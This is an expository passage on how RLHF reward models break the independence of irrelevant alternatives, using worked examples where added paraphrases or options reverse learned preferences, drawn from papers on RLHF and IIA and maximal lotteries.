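The Boltzmann rule's problem with near-copies, shown earlier with the identical buses, also affects language models, because most answers can be paraphrased in many ways. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which 60% of people want one kind of message and 40% want another. When people choose between one message of each kind, 60% pick the popular kind, and the reward model correctly scores it higher, by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If a second message of the popular kind is added, the people who prefer that kind split evenly between its two messages, so the three messages get 30%, 30% and 40% of the picks. The reward model then scores the unpopular kind higher, by ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29.

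One test used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. GPT-4 also played the raters, and was instructed to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. A reward model trained on pairs predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time. When each training comparison instead offered one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy on new pairs fell below 50%, because the reward model tended to favour the short answers.

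The models are old and the raters were simulated, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on either. If 70% of picks are divided among three informative answers, each gets about 23%, and the one short answer gets 30%. Developers do collect choices from longer lists, such as when a customer service agent picks one of several suggested replies.

Some training methods fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reproduce the variety of people's preferences, uses the probability of a message as its reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the popular kind of message to the unpopular kind in each pair, and the popular kind has 10 possible wordings while the unpopular kind has 100. To match the raters, every popular wording must be 1.5 times as probable as an unpopular one. The popular kind then has a total probability of 15/115, or 13%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers,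 because there are more ways to word them.

They leave better methods to later work, but suggest that a developer could turn a choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices. This doesn't necessarily help. In the Oppenheimer example, each pick of the short answer would count as three wins over informative answers, while each pick of an informative answer would count as only one win over the short answer. The short answer would still come out ahead, winning an average of 0.9 comparisons per question and losing 0.7. Asking raters to rank all four answers would fix this, because the 70% who want information would place all three informative answers above the short one. The developer could also use the similarity weights that Procaccia and colleagues proposed for cloned responses, if it can measure similarity well enough.

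When raters disagree, adding or removing one option can reverse the ranking of the others, even if the data are genuine pairwise comparisons. In the example of the three answer lengths, the long answer would get the highest reward if the short one were not in the data. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a similar reversal in a simulation. With two options, RLHF favoured B, the majority's choice. With a third option added, it gave almost all the probability to R, the option it had previously rejected. The paper's alternative, a voting rule called a maximal lottery, kept B's probability close to 1 in both cases. But this rule follows the majority, so among the three answer lengths it would select the long answer, which 45% of the raters like least.
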